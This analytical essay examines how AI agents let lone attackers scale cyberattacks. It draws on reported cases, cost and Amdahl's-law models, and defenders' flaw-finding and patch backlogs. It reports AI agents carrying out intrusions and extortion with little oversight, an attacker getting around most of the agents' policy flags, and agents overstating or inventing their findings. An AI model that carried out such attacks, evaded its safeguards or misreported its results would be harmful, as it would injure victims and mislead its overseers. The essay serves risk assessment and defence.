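Suppose a hacker works 200 hours a month and each victim takes 50 hours, so the hacker can attack four victims a month. If AI agents do 80% of the work, each victim takes ten hours of the hacker's time, and the hacker can attack 20. If agents do 90%, the hacker can attack 40. Output is inversely proportional to the share of work left to the human, so automating the last few percentage points increases it most. Cutting the human's share from 10% to 5% would double output again.

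This assumes that the hacker can run enough agents, doesn't run out of vulnerable targets and can trust the results. If checking the agents' work added two hours per victim, the figure would fall from 40 to about 29.

Agents also keep working when the attacker stops. A person who works 50 hours a week is away for the other 118. Anthropic's 2026 report describes a Chinese-speaking espionage group, including two undergraduates, that targeted about fifty organisations. Its agents kept collecting documents and looking for software flaws while their owners were away.

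### Seventeen victims in a month

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes one criminal who used the company's coding agent, Claude Code, to steal data from organisations and threaten to publish it. The operation may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. Most of the ransom demands were between $75,000 and $500,000, and a few were higher. The criminal let Claude help decide which data to take and how much to ask for.

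Anthropic concluded that a single operator can now have the impact of a whole criminal team, but it doesn't say how large a team or how it reached that conclusion. The agents multiplied the labour of someone who already had skill. Anthropic calls the operator in this case sophisticated, and according to a later comparison with another case, humans were still very much directing the work.

It is unclear how much the criminal made, because Anthropic reports only demands and no payments. If all 17 organisations had paid a sum within the main range of demands, the criminal would have collected between $1.3 million and $8.5 million.

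Another person Anthropic caught that summer is a better example of someone who lacked the necessary skill. This person sold ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays, to other criminals for $400 to $1,200. They could not build its core parts without Claude. But Anthropic does not say how many people the ransomware harmed.

### A state group for comparison

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying campaign that it attributes with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the group as well resourced and professionally coordinated. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a handful of them.

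Anthropic estimates that Claude carried out 80–90% of the hands-on work and that people supplied 10–20% of the total effort. According to Anthropic's summary of the case, the people chose the targets and then stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points in each campaign. At that ratio, each person could do the work of five to ten.

Anthropic also gives two examples from within the campaign. In one, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. In the other, Claude worked for two to six hours and a person for five to twenty minutes. The human share in these examples is about 3–5%. The overall estimate is higher, presumably because people also had to pick the targets and set up the system that ran the agents. They also had to check Claude's results, since it often overstated what it had found and sometimes made things up.

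Outside experts doubted the 80–90% figure. In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, Katerina Mitrokotsa, a professor of cybersecurity at the University of St. Gallen, said the errors pointed to advanced automation under human direction, and that existing software could have saved about as much work. Seun Ajao of Manchester Metropolitan University found much of the account plausible but probably overstated. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and New York University, considered the attacks trivial but thought the important change was that an AI system had largely coordinated them.

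heise's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* reports that the security researcher Daniel Card called the announcement a "marketing stunt", and that Kevin Beaumont complained that Anthropic had published none of the digital traces that would let other defenders look for the same attackers.

The estimate is also weak because Anthropic can see only what happens on Claude. Suppose its records show 90 hours of work by agents and 10 by people. If the spies spent another 50 hours planning among themselves, the human share was 60 hours out of 150, or 40% rather than 10%. Counting work by other companies' models would lower the human share.

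A lone criminal hit 17 organisations, while a state group managed a handful. The criminal took whoever turned out to be vulnerable, but the state group wanted particular organisations, and finding 17 weak targets among thousands is much easier than getting into 17 chosen in advance. Agents therefore probably help a lone actor most when any victim will do, as with extortion, and least when the actor is after one specific victim.

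### Attackers with little skill

The cases from 2026 involve less skilled attackers. Between 11 January and 18 February, a Russian-speaking attacker got into more than 600 network security devices in over 55 countries, or about 15 a day. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) concludes that the attacker was probably one person or a small group with low to medium skill. Amazon's investigators think an attack on this scale would previously have required a much larger and more skilled team.

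The attacker got into many systems but did not get far into most of them. Nearly all attacks beyond the simplest failed, and the attacker could not adapt when conditions differed from the AI's plan. When defences were good, the attacker moved on to other targets. Amazon saw preparations that often precede ransomware, but does not describe a ransom attack.

The clearest example of a low-skilled person using agents became public in June. Researchers at OALABS, a security research group, obtained the records of more than 1,000 sessions in which one man used Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. He used them to break into at least 14 companies. According to Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026), he often gave only vague instructions, and Claude worked out the rest. Across the sessions, the two agents flagged violations of their developers' policies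 only ten times, and he got around most of those flags.

He still had to keep starting the agents and directing them. A thousand sessions for 14 companies is about 70 per company, although nobody has reported how many were wasted or how long the campaign took.

The researchers found no evidence that he earned anything from the stolen data, as TechRadar's *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex* also notes. He had asked Claude to improve his CV, which contained his full name and education. He was also running the agents on somebody else's computer, and the owner noticed, copied his files and gave them to the researchers. Claude could make up for his ignorance of computer security because he asked it to, but he apparently never asked it how to avoid being identified, or didn't realise that he needed to.

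### The political hacker

Anthropic's 2026 report contains the case with the most obvious lasting harm. In the spring of that year, one French-speaking person attacked European political parties, media organisations, think tanks and the companies that supply their software. The hacker had 42 targets and broke into at least 14 of them. The campaign lasted about a month and ran entirely on AI access stolen from paying customers.

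The hacker took an estimated 12 to 26 gigabytes of data, including records of party members and donors, a mailbox of 15,000 messages and application forms from students, some of them minors. Another theft yielded about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions.

After stealing the data, the hacker combined it with tens of millions of records from earlier leaks, including national health identifiers, and built a search engine for the collection. Anyone who found it on the dark web, the part of the internet that hides who runs a site, could look up people linked to the targeted political movement by name. Such a service would normally take several programmers to build, but Anthropic says one person created the whole platform.

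The company lists this case among those in which agents attacked several victims in parallel for hours or days with minimal supervision. It says that in all its cases, people kept the decisions that mattered most to them, such as choosing targets and reviewing results. It presents the case as an example of AI turning a minor activist into an advanced threat, but doesn't say what this person could do before using AI, so the facts would fit a professional programmer with a political grudge equally well.

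| Case | Attacker | Skill | Victims | Duration | Left to the human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion, August 2025 | One criminal | High | At least 17 organisations | About a month | Directing the work throughout |
| Espionage, November 2025 | State-sponsored group | High | About 30 targets, a handful breached | Not reported | 10–20% of the effort |
| Security devices, February 2026 | One person or a small group | Low to medium | Over 600 devices | Five and a half weeks | Not estimated |
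| Company breaches, June 2026 | One man | Low | At least 14 companies | Not reported | Mostly vague instructions |
| Political data, September 2026 | One activist | Unknown | 42 targets, at least 14 breached | About a month | Little for hours or days at a time |

The dates are publication dates. The victim counts are not comparable, because one organisation may own many devices, and the target lists include organisations that the attackers never breached.

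### Do sophisticated attacks still need sophisticated attackers?

Anthropic concludes from its 2026 cases that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers." It argues that AI has removed the gap in labour and tools between state operations and individuals. In its account, the political hacker, several criminals and a Russian espionage group all ran campaigns against many victims, which would have taken many skilled people a year earlier. Investigators can therefore no longer tell from the quality of an attack who is behind it.

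The recorded cases are good evidence that one person can carry out sophisticated attacks with AI, if "sophisticated" means handling many victims at once with software written for the purpose. Amazon independently reached a similar conclusion. The evidence is much weaker if "sophisticated" means defeating good defences. The attacker in Amazon's case could not defeat them, and Anthropic says the attacks in its report were of familiar kinds.

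Evidence from the network company Cisco also suggests that skill still limits what hackers can do with AI. Its researchers studied records of hackers' work with several companies' AI systems. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that experienced hackers gained a great deal, while novices made the software they wanted but struggled to do much with it. One hacker of novice to intermediate ability used an AI-built system to check 9,180 computers and took data from 54 of them (0.6%).

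A rate that low would be impractical for an attacker who had to check each target by hand, but 54 victims is a good result for someone whose software does the checking. Agents let an unskilled person find the easiest victims among a very large number of targets, while an expert is still needed for the other 99.4%. This may explain how Cisco and Anthropic could both be right.

The line between the two is probably moving. Anthropic's hacking cases involved its ordinary models, not the more powerful Fable and Mythos models. By October 2026, *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* (Forlini, 2026) was reporting that hackers were becoming "AI agent babysitters", and *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (Claims Journal, 2026) was reporting that a single hacker had broken into the websites of more than 100 companies.

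### What 832 banned accounts add

Five striking cases are weak evidence about ordinary attackers. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious computer activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It included only those with enough detail to match the user's activities to a standard catalogue of attack techniques, so the 832 are not a random sample of banned accounts and are even less representative of attackers in general.

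Each account received a risk score from 0 to 100, the sum of ratings for how threatening the user seemed, how much the model contributed to the harm they asked for, and how much harm resulted or could have resulted. Because the ratings are added, a user who built harmful software but never used it can still score fairly high. The score measures how worrying a case is and doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed.

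In the first half-year, 33% of the accounts scored medium or higher. In the second, 56% did.

Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of this rise. In principle it could explain all of it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 riskier users and 2,000 low-risk users are active in each half-year. If the company at first catches a tenth of each group, it bans 100 riskier users and 200 low-risk ones, so 33% of the banned users are riskier. If it later catches a quarter of the riskier users and still a tenth of the low-risk ones, it bans 250 and 200, and the riskier share rises to 56% even though the mix of active users is the same.

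The researchers reply that users were also asking for different things. Requests to build harmful software became less common, and requests that imply the user was already inside someone else's network became more common. That is some evidence of a real change, but a company that got better at spotting serious attackers would also see more requests of the second kind. The models improved over the same year, which makes a real rise plausible, though its size is unknown.

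Guru and colleagues also measured how technical skill relates to the rest of the risk score. They removed skill from the score, so as not to compare skill with itself, and found a correlation of r = 0.28, on a scale from −1 to 1 where zero means no linear relationship. Differences in skill therefore account for only about 8% of the variation in the rest of the score (0.28² ≈ 0.08). Removing skill hardly changed the ranking of the accounts, and the six riskiest stayed in the same order.

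This fits Anthropic's claim about sophisticated attackers, but two features of the study could make the link between skill and the score look weaker than it is. Unskilled people who achieved nothing worth describing are less likely to be among the 832, and including them would probably strengthen the link. The score also adds together things that skill may affect in opposite ways, since a novice needs more help from the model while an expert can do more harm with it. The total could therefore show little connection with skill even if each part had a strong one.

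The study shows how unusual the famous cases are. About 69% of the 832 users had the model help them develop software or other tools for attacks, but only 54 (6.5%) used it to move from one system to another inside a victim's network. Those 54 had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all 832. Most malicious users were getting help with preparation, and only a small minority had something like the output of a team, at least until March 2026.

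### Who reports the cases

Most of this evidence comes from one company, Anthropic, writing about misuse of its own product. Its investigators find the activity, decide who was responsible, ban the accounts and publish the results, as *Threat Intelligence* explains. Readers mostly have to trust the investigators' account of what the records contain.

Anthropic also picks the cases. It says those in its 2026 report are the most notable and novel activity it has found, not typical misuse. The cases can therefore show what one person has managed to do, but not how often it happens.

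Anthropic has conflicting interests in reporting these cases, because a report that criminals did a team's work with Claude advertises how capable Claude is but also reveals that its safeguards failed. The 2026 report came out while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and two days after one of its researchers resigned over safety, according to WDBO's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026), an Associated Press story. These circumstances are a reason to give more weight to cases that outsiders documented, but they don't show that Anthropic's cases are false or exaggerated.

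The June case is the most valuable of these because OALABS had the man's complete sessions, including his own instructions, and had no AI product to defend or promote. Amazon's investigation relied on the attacker's own files. Both investigations found one person, or very few, working at a scale that used to need more people, so the evidence for this basic pattern doesn't depend on Anthropic's own reports.

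Outsiders have their own selection problem. OALABS, Amazon and Cisco learned what they did because attackers left files where others could find them. Cisco Talos acknowledges in *Keep going bro, you've got this* that its material exists because hackers make mistakes. Careless attackers are probably less skilled than average, so these studies may make hackers who use AI look more amateurish than they are. A skilled lone hacker who runs an open-weight model on a private machine and leaves nothing behind would appear in neither kind of evidence.

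No source had a comparison group, so nobody knows how many organisations the extortionist would have reached without AI. If the number is three a month, AI increased it nearly sixfold, but if it is ten, the increase was less than twofold. Young people working alone or in groups of three caused widespread disruption long before AI agents existed, so a large number of victims doesn't by itself prove that AI was the cause.

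### Breaches and damage

Getting into an organisation's computers is a step towards harming it, and the cases vary in how much harm followed. The extortionist's demands may have gone unpaid. The man with 14 breaches apparently earned nothing. The political hacker exposed people's data, and nobody can fully undo that. None of the accounts of these five cases mentions a death or an injury, although the extortionist's victims included organisations holding data for hospitals and emergency services, where an outage could cause one.

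Victims are also hard to count. In another of Anthropic's 2026 cases, criminals broke into one software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. This could count as one breach or 200, though the attackers did not do 200 times the work of a single breach.

Anthropic also distinguishes how autonomous an operation is from how much harm it does. Agents that need little supervision make an operation faster, larger and cheaper, but a person directed every step of the operations behind several of the most serious break-ins in its 2026 report. The company thinks AI has lowered attackers' costs but hasn't much changed what they can gain from each victim.

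Lower costs still matter, because they change who is worth attacking. Suppose that extorting a small firm brings in $1,000 on average, counting those that refuse to pay. If the attack takes $2,000 of skilled labour, it loses money and criminals have no reason to attempt it. If agents reduce the cost to $300, the attacker makes an average of $700 per firm. Of the three factors of expected harm, the recorded cases are mainly evidence of a higher attempt rate, and much of the increase is likely to fall on organisations that were previously too small to be worth attacking.

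## Many copies at once, for attackers and defenders

The number of extra attacks the lower costs will bring depends on how hard it is to add another attacker. A criminal who wants a second skilled hacker has to find one, trust them and share the money. With an AI model, the hard part is getting the first copy to do the task. Each further copy has the same skill and needs only more computing time.

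The cost of n attempts is then roughly

total cost = F + n × c

where F is the fixed cost of getting the first copy to work and c is the computing cost of each attempt. If F is $10,000 and c is $5, ten attempts cost about $1,005 each, while 10,000 attempts cost $6 each. Hired hackers offer no such discount, because the last attempt takes as many hours of somebody's labour as the first.

Copying an AI system doesn't make it more skilled. If one copy can't get past a good defence, a thousand copies usually can't either, since they tend to get stuck in the same places. An attacker gains most by pointing each copy at a different target.

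### A hundred break-ins for $5,000

Reuters' *How one hacker used AI agents and a few thousand dollars* (2026) describes the clearest example so far. From 25 September, a Chinese-speaking hacker used AI agents to attack online shops in the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan. Snorre Fagerland, a researcher at the security company NorForge, could watch because the hacker had left the agents' control panels open to anyone on the internet.

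By mid-October the agents had tried to break into more than 1,200 sites and had succeeded at more than 100 companies, according to Claims Journal, which carried the Reuters story. The hacker's instructions were under 100 Chinese characters long. A successful break-in typically took around 23 hours, and Fagerland put the computing bill for the whole campaign at roughly $5,000. That gives

success rate = 100 / 1,200 ≈ 8%

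cost per target = $5,000 / 1,200 ≈ $4

cost per breach = $5,000 / 100 = $50

The division is correct, but the inputs are rough. According to Radar Digital's *AI agents breach more than 100 sites with Cairn tool* (2026), NorForge estimated that each project cost about $5, including the failed ones, and that about 10% succeeded, which also gives $50 a breach. NorForge had no record of how much computing the agents used, so nobody can check the $5. The two tallies count different things. Fagerland, writing as Snorre in *Inside Cairn* (2026), found over 1,100 attack projects on 14 control panels, while Reuters counted websites.

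The price looks low. If a project ran for 23 hours, $5 is about 22 cents an hour, compared with the $6 an hour that Latent.Space gave for GPT-6 Astra. Possible reasons for the gap are that agents spend much of their time waiting for a website to respond, that many of the failed projects may have ended early, and that the hacker seems to have used a mixture of models. But at $6 an hour for the full 23 hours, each target would have cost $138 and each breach about $1,650, or 33 times the published figure. Even that is probably less than a skilled person would charge for several days' work.

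At 23 hours each, 1,200 attempts would take 27,600 hours. To fit them into three weeks, the hacker would have needed to run about 55 at once, day and night. A person working 50 hours a week would take more than ten years to put in the same hours. These figures are too high if the failed attempts ended sooner.

Reuters could not establish how much data the hacker took, if any. The farm equipment maker Deere said it had no sign that anyone had accessed sensitive information. The appliance company SharkNinja said the hack had hit a separate site with product support information, and the engine maker Cummins was investigating a possible attack on a supplier-run site. Two smaller businesses acknowledged a breach, and the other victims did not reply.

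EconoTimes' *One Operator's AI Agents Breach Websites at More Than 100 Companies* (2026) reports that NorForge confirmed one of the claimed intrusions by checking the victim's website. The total of more than 100 therefore seems to come largely from the agents' own records, and agents sometimes overstate their successes, as Claude did in the Chinese espionage campaign. It is also uncertain whether one person was responsible, since Reuters describes a single hacker and NorForge describes a group.

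NorForge thinks the hacker wanted to keep access to the shops' payment systems and make money from it later. If so, the $50 bought an opportunity to steal, and nobody knows how often the hacker used it. A smaller campaign, which the security firm Gambit documented in September, did more proven harm. Agents got into 25 companies, and the attackers took at least 600,000 credit card records.

An 8% success rate may also be unusually high. CybersecAsia's *Autonomous AI agent scans 460 targets, exposes hacking infrastructure after error* (2026) describes another Chinese-speaking criminal whose agent scanned more than 460 targets and broke into at least three, or about 0.7%. A scan can be much less thorough than a 23-hour attempt, so the two rates are not strictly comparable.

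### When a cheap attempt pays

If each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability s, a success costs c / s on average. An attack makes money if the average gain per success, v, is larger than that, which means

s > c / v

Suppose a breached shop is worth $1,000 to a criminal. At $4 a target, the criminal profits if more than 0.4% of attempts succeed, so even the campaign that breached three of 460 targets would make money.

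The expected number of victims is n × s, so it grows in proportion to the number of attempts. At the same rates, $50,000 would pay for 12,000 attempts and lead to about 1,000 breaches. In practice, the growth would slow down because a hacker who starts with the most promising shops will find the later ones harder to breach or less valuable, and because a larger campaign is more likely to attract attention.

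A shared weakness, like a shared AI model, changes the range of outcomes but not the average. If 1,200 independent attempts each had an 8.3% chance of success, about 80 to 120 would usually succeed. If every attempt depended on the same flaw, and there was an 8.3% chance that nobody had fixed it, the hacker would get into all 1,200 sites or none. Real campaigns fall in between. Attackers who spread copies over many weaknesses get a steady income, while those who rely on one will mostly fail and occasionally cause a disaster.

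### When one slow step sets the pace

Many harmful projects include physical steps that take a fixed time, so running more copies of a model speeds up only the rest of the work. Suppose a project takes 100 days, 50 of which are waiting that nobody can shorten. Ten copies that share the other work perfectly would finish it in five days, for a total of 55. A thousand copies would cut the total to just over 50 days, and no number of copies could bring it below 50.

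Computer scientists call the general rule Amdahl's law. If a fraction f of the time can't be shortened and n copies split the rest, then

speed-up = 1 / (f + (1 − f) / n)

| Share of time that can't be shortened | 10 copies | 1,000 copies | No limit on copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 times as fast | 1,000 times | No limit |
| 10% | 5.3 times | 9.9 times | 10 times |
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |
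| 90% | 1.1 times | 1.1 times | 1.1 times |

This probably overstates how much the copies help, because it assumes that the remaining work can be divided neatly among them. Often it can't. METR gives the example of debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes the next fault.

Even a small share of physical work limits how much extra copies can speed up a task. If a tenth of the original time is fixed, going from ten copies to a thousand costs 100 times as much but less than doubles the speed. Amodei includes the same limit in his picture of future AI, where millions of copies work at 10 to 100 times human speed but may have to wait for "the response time of the physical world" or of the software they use.

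Better advice can still save time on a slow step by reducing how often someone has to repeat it. A person who needs two month-long rounds instead of four finishes in half the time. One skilled adviser is enough for this, whereas a thousand copies with the same blind spot would all recommend the same unnecessary round. The novices in the Active Site trial could ask their models as many questions as they liked, but still had only 39 sessions in the laboratory.

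Someone could also run several physical projects at once, but each would need its own space, materials and physical labor, none of which a model supplies. Even with a thousand copies of a model, Kaczynski would still have had to do all the physical work himself.

However, physical bottlenecks slow each project without limiting how many people can start one. If a model helps 1,000 people, each has to wait for the slow steps in their own project, but they all wait at the same time. Bottlenecks therefore limit what one person can do with many copies much more than they limit the total risk from many people with one copy each.

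### An attempt to estimate the change in risk

The most detailed attempt to put numbers on AI's effect on computer crime comes from the research organisation SaferAI and its partners. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models, each for one type of attacker, target and method. They range from amateurs who send fraudulent emails to states that spy. Every model has the same form:

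yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

This splits the attempt rate into how many people try and how often each of them tries. An attack has several steps and every one has to work, so its chance of success is the product of the chances for each step. With five steps at 80% each, the attack succeeds 33% of the time. If AI raises each step to 90%, it succeeds 59% of the time, so modest help at every step can nearly double the chance of success.

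Murray and colleagues first estimated each factor for a world in which attackers got no real benefit from AI, using records from before attackers widely used it. They then asked how the factors would change if attackers had unrestricted use of an AI system that could solve certain problems from two sets of computer security tests. One set uses real flaws that companies had paid people to find. The leading models of October 2025 could solve just over half of one set and an eighth of the other.

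Murray and colleagues invited 43 security experts to make the estimates, and nine agreed. These experts worked on only one of the nine models, ransomware against small firms, and revised their figures after discussing them. Covering every model this way would have taken too long, so the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five imaginary experts and produce estimates for each one. One human expert checked the results for implausible values. The researchers then used a computer to draw many random values from the estimates and see how the uncertainties combined.

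In seven of the nine models, AI at the level of late 2025 increased the expected damage. The increase was largest for amateurs sending fraudulent emails, because AI could already write convincing personal messages and research their recipients. Ransomware gangs gained much more against small firms than against large ones, which fits the view that lower costs mostly endanger victims who were previously not worth attacking.

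AI reduced the expected damage in two models, state espionage and ransomware against large firms. The simulated experts argued that AI tools of that time would slow skilled attackers down and could mislead them, since they already had good methods. This is plausible, because an expert who has to check an assistant's work for mistakes may be slower than one without an assistant.

But Murray and colleagues think part of the fall comes from how the simulated experts expressed uncertainty. Suppose the original estimate is $1 million of damage, with a one in ten chance of $50 million, which averages $5.9 million. If a simulated expert raises the usual figure to $1.2 million but leaves out the rare disaster, the average drops to $1.2 million, and AI appears to reduce the damage. The two reductions are therefore weak evidence that AI hinders anyone.

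The simulated experts were probably too cautious in general. For ransomware against small firms, where estimates from both simulated and human experts exist, the two groups agreed closely on the chance of success. The simulated experts' estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower than the humans'. The humans' estimate of the rise in total damage was in some cases more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate.

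No single factor explained the increases across the nine models, and the number of attempts per attacker never contributed the most. The simulated experts reasoned that more attempts would draw more police attention and require equipment that attackers lacked. The October 2026 campaign suggests that they underestimated how much the number of attempts could grow, at least against online shops. They may have been right about the attention, since a researcher was watching the hacker within about a week.

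Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. Attackers rarely publish their failures and victims often hide their losses, so even the figures for the world without AI are uncertain. The estimates also assume that defences stay the same while AI improves the attacks.

Broader surveys give even less guidance on lone actors. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 kinds of AI risk. The experts put the chance that AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks would cause a catastrophe within five years at over 10%, even with practical countermeasures. That category includes attacks by states, and a catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths or a loss of more than $100 billion. The experts also gave each of the 24 risks a chance above 5% with countermeasures. If the risks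 were independent, these estimates would imply at least a 71% chance of a catastrophe by late 2030. The risks overlap, so the implied chance is lower, but the experts may still have overestimated small probabilities.

### Defenders can rent the same copies

A company can use AI agents to find flaws in its own software and fix them before criminals find them. Anthropic and its partners do this on a large scale in a programme called Glasswing, using Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic reports that it has scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, which support much of the internet. One partner, the security company Palo Alto Networks, put out a release with over five times its usual number of patches. The model also helped a partner bank stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer.

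When attackers and defenders have the same model, the order in which they use it matters more than the fact that an attacker needs only one way in while a defender has to close them all. Suppose a program has 20 serious flaws and the model can find 15 of them. If the defender runs the model first and repairs all 15, an attacker with the same model finds nothing. Copies of a model tend to share blind spots, so running more of them gains the attacker little, and the five remaining flaws stay hidden. This protection lasts until a better model comes out and both sides race to find those flaws.

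The defender wins this race only by repairing the flaws, and having a list of them isn't enough.

### Flaws found, fixed and exploited in 2026

Software companies and researchers record newly published flaws in a public catalogue. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new entries for 2026 by 13 November. Another tracker, which counts slightly fewer, had 48,150 for all of 2025. A VulnCheck researcher attributes most of what the firm is seeing to AI. Glasswing had contributed 442 entries by 9 November, or about 0.4%. Most come from the many other people and companies that now search code with AI.

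Attackers use only a small share of the flaws, which according to VulnCheck has stayed near 1.4%. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) cites a VulnCheck researcher who said in July that AI was so far helping people find flaws more than exploit them.

When the total number of flaws doubles and the share exploited stays at about 1.4%, the number exploited still doubles, from about 670 last year to about 1,400 this year. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) found a rise of that size and concludes that AI is measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation. Woollacott (2026), in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*, puts the growth in exploitation at almost 100%.

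Cisco's researchers found a smaller rise. Hinton (2026), in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*, reports that published flaws rose 105% in a year, while additions to the US government's list of flaws confirmed to have been used in attacks rose 37%. By that measure, the exploited share fell by about a third. However, the lists have different rules for what they include, and attackers may not yet have exploited the newest flaws. All three sources report that exploitation has increased, and none found it growing much faster than discovery.

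Microsoft's October update covered 1,415 flaws, of which attackers had already exploited one. Before June, the company's monthly updates averaged about 100 flaws.

### Why fixing is slower than finding

Anthropic publishes a running count of the flaws its models find in open-source software. By May 2026 it had reported 1,596 flaws to the software's maintainers and knew of 97 repairs, according to Openwall (2026), a security mailing list. The number of reported flaws has since grown a great deal, and the number of known repairs has grown much less.

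| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws the models identified | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | About 5,000 |
| Marked as fixed | 202 |

The first four figures come from Anthropic, which says human review limits the pace. The last comes from VulnCheck, which examined the record five months into the project. The reports counted at each stage did not all pass through the stage before, because Anthropic sent about 3,200 straight to maintainers and says some may be wrong. Anthropic may also miss repairs that nobody announced. Even so, maintainers had apparently fixed only about one in 25 reported flaws.

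VulnCheck also criticizes the quality of the findings. The record contained more withdrawn or duplicate findings than fixed ones, which made the firm doubt Anthropic's claim that over 90% of the findings it had checked were real. It cites curl, a widely used program for transferring data, whose lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, received five findings. Three were false, one was a harmless bug and one was a real security flaw. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the company lowered several of its totals in November after discovering that many of its reports described the same flaws. A flaw can be real and reported twice, so duplicates don't contradict the claim about accuracy, but a maintainer still has to spend time reading both reports.

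Amdahl's law now puts defenders at a disadvantage. Finding flaws is almost entirely computer work, so every extra copy speeds it up. Repairs speed up less, because somebody has to check that the report is right, change the code without breaking anything that depends on it, and publish the new version. Suppose a volunteer can handle five reports a week and used to receive four. If AI raises that to 25, the backlog grows by 20 a week and passes 1,000 within a year. VulnCheck reports that companies' security teams and open-source maintainers were already overwhelmed in June.

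Agents can also check reports and write fixes, which shortens the backlog for anyone with staff to supervise them. Microsoft's increase from 100 fixes a month to 1,415 shows that a rich company can speed up fixes as well as discovery. A volunteer who maintains a small program can't easily do the same, even though large companies may depend on that program.

A software fix protects only those who install it. In August 2026, the maker of a widely used type of office software released an emergency fix for flaws that attackers were already using. SC Media reports that another attacker began preparing four days later and eventually sent hundreds of AI agents against systems that were still vulnerable. An attacker with many copies can now try every organisation that is slow to update, so a delay of a week or two is more dangerous than when each attempt took a person's time.

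Defenders could save effort by first fixing the 1.4% of flaws that have been exploited. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) recommends setting priorities by evidence of attacks, how exposed a system is and how serious its failure would be, rather than by a flaw's severity score alone. This works well for flaws that criminals already use, but it gives less protection to the first victims, because the evidence comes from the attacks on them.

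Cisco's researchers expect the surge in discovered flaws to level off once AI has worked through old code. If they are right, the present backlog is a large one-time problem. But programmers keep adding new code, and a stronger model may find flaws in old code that earlier models missed.

### Why defence may do better in cyber than in biology

Amodei expects AI-led attacks to become the main form of cyberattack and to threaten computer systems more seriously than anything before. He worries less about them than about biological attacks, because cyberattacks are much less likely to kill people and because he sees "at least some hope" that defenders who invest enough can keep up with AI attacks or even get ahead of them.

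He expects less from defence in biology. A disease spreads by itself, while detection, vaccination and treatment require organising large numbers of people. Unless the response is extremely fast, much of the damage happens before it begins. He wants governments and companies to develop early warning systems, cleaner indoor air and faster vaccines. He thinks future technology might shift the balance, but he does not rely on that.

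Morris's worm spread by itself, as diseases do, so the better contrast between the two fields is in how the remedy spreads. Anyone with a connection could copy the fix for the worm for free, while a vaccine has to be manufactured, delivered and given to each person by appointment. Computers, unlike people, can also be disconnected, wiped and restored from a backup.

Amodei's hope depends on the investment, and evidence from 2026 so far only partly supports that hope. Large software companies are fixing many more vulnerabilities, and exploitation hasn't outpaced discovery. But many open-source projects are falling behind, and hospitals and small firms often run old software for years. Amodei's company also has a commercial reason to be optimistic, since it sells the models that defenders would use.

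Slow physical steps protect people from a biological attack only until the release. After that, the attacker has nothing left to do, and the delays affect only the people making and delivering the treatment. Amodei therefore considers prevention, such as safeguards on the models, the main defence in biology, at least until the technology for responding improves.

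## How AI help differs from search engines, hired criminals and accomplices

Safeguards on AI models prevent harm only if the people they block can't get equally good help elsewhere. A malicious person could always look things up, pay a criminal or ask a friend. These options differ in what they provide, how much they cost and how likely they are to get the person caught. Uplift trials don't measure the risk of getting caught.

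### Published information and search

Searching costs almost nothing, but it gives every reader the same pages. Kempkey and colleagues point out that a manual can't answer a follow-up question, adapt its instructions to the reader's situation or work out what went wrong. The reader has to do all of that. An AI system can do much of it, though the novices in the Active Site trial often got wrong advice.

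This advantage may matter less than it seems. Bomb-making manuals have been freely available for decades, and Kempkey and colleagues note that no surge of sophisticated attacks followed, because getting materials and using them undetected was harder than reading the instructions. The Washington think tank CSIS argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* that much of what AI offers an attacker is already online, and that AI mainly organises and personalises it faster. It cites a November 2025 bombing in Delhi, in which Indian investigators allege that the main accused used both YouTube and ChatGPT to learn about a weapon, so the chatbot seems to have supplemented published material rather than replaced it.

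Searching rarely exposes anyone who is not already under suspicion, though investigators can use the search history afterwards. Conversations with a chatbot are usually more incriminating. A search for a building's opening hours reveals very little, whereas a chatbot user might ask for them in the middle of a long complaint about the people inside. A rented AI system therefore leaves a fuller record than a search engine, though it also gives better help.

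### Criminals for hire

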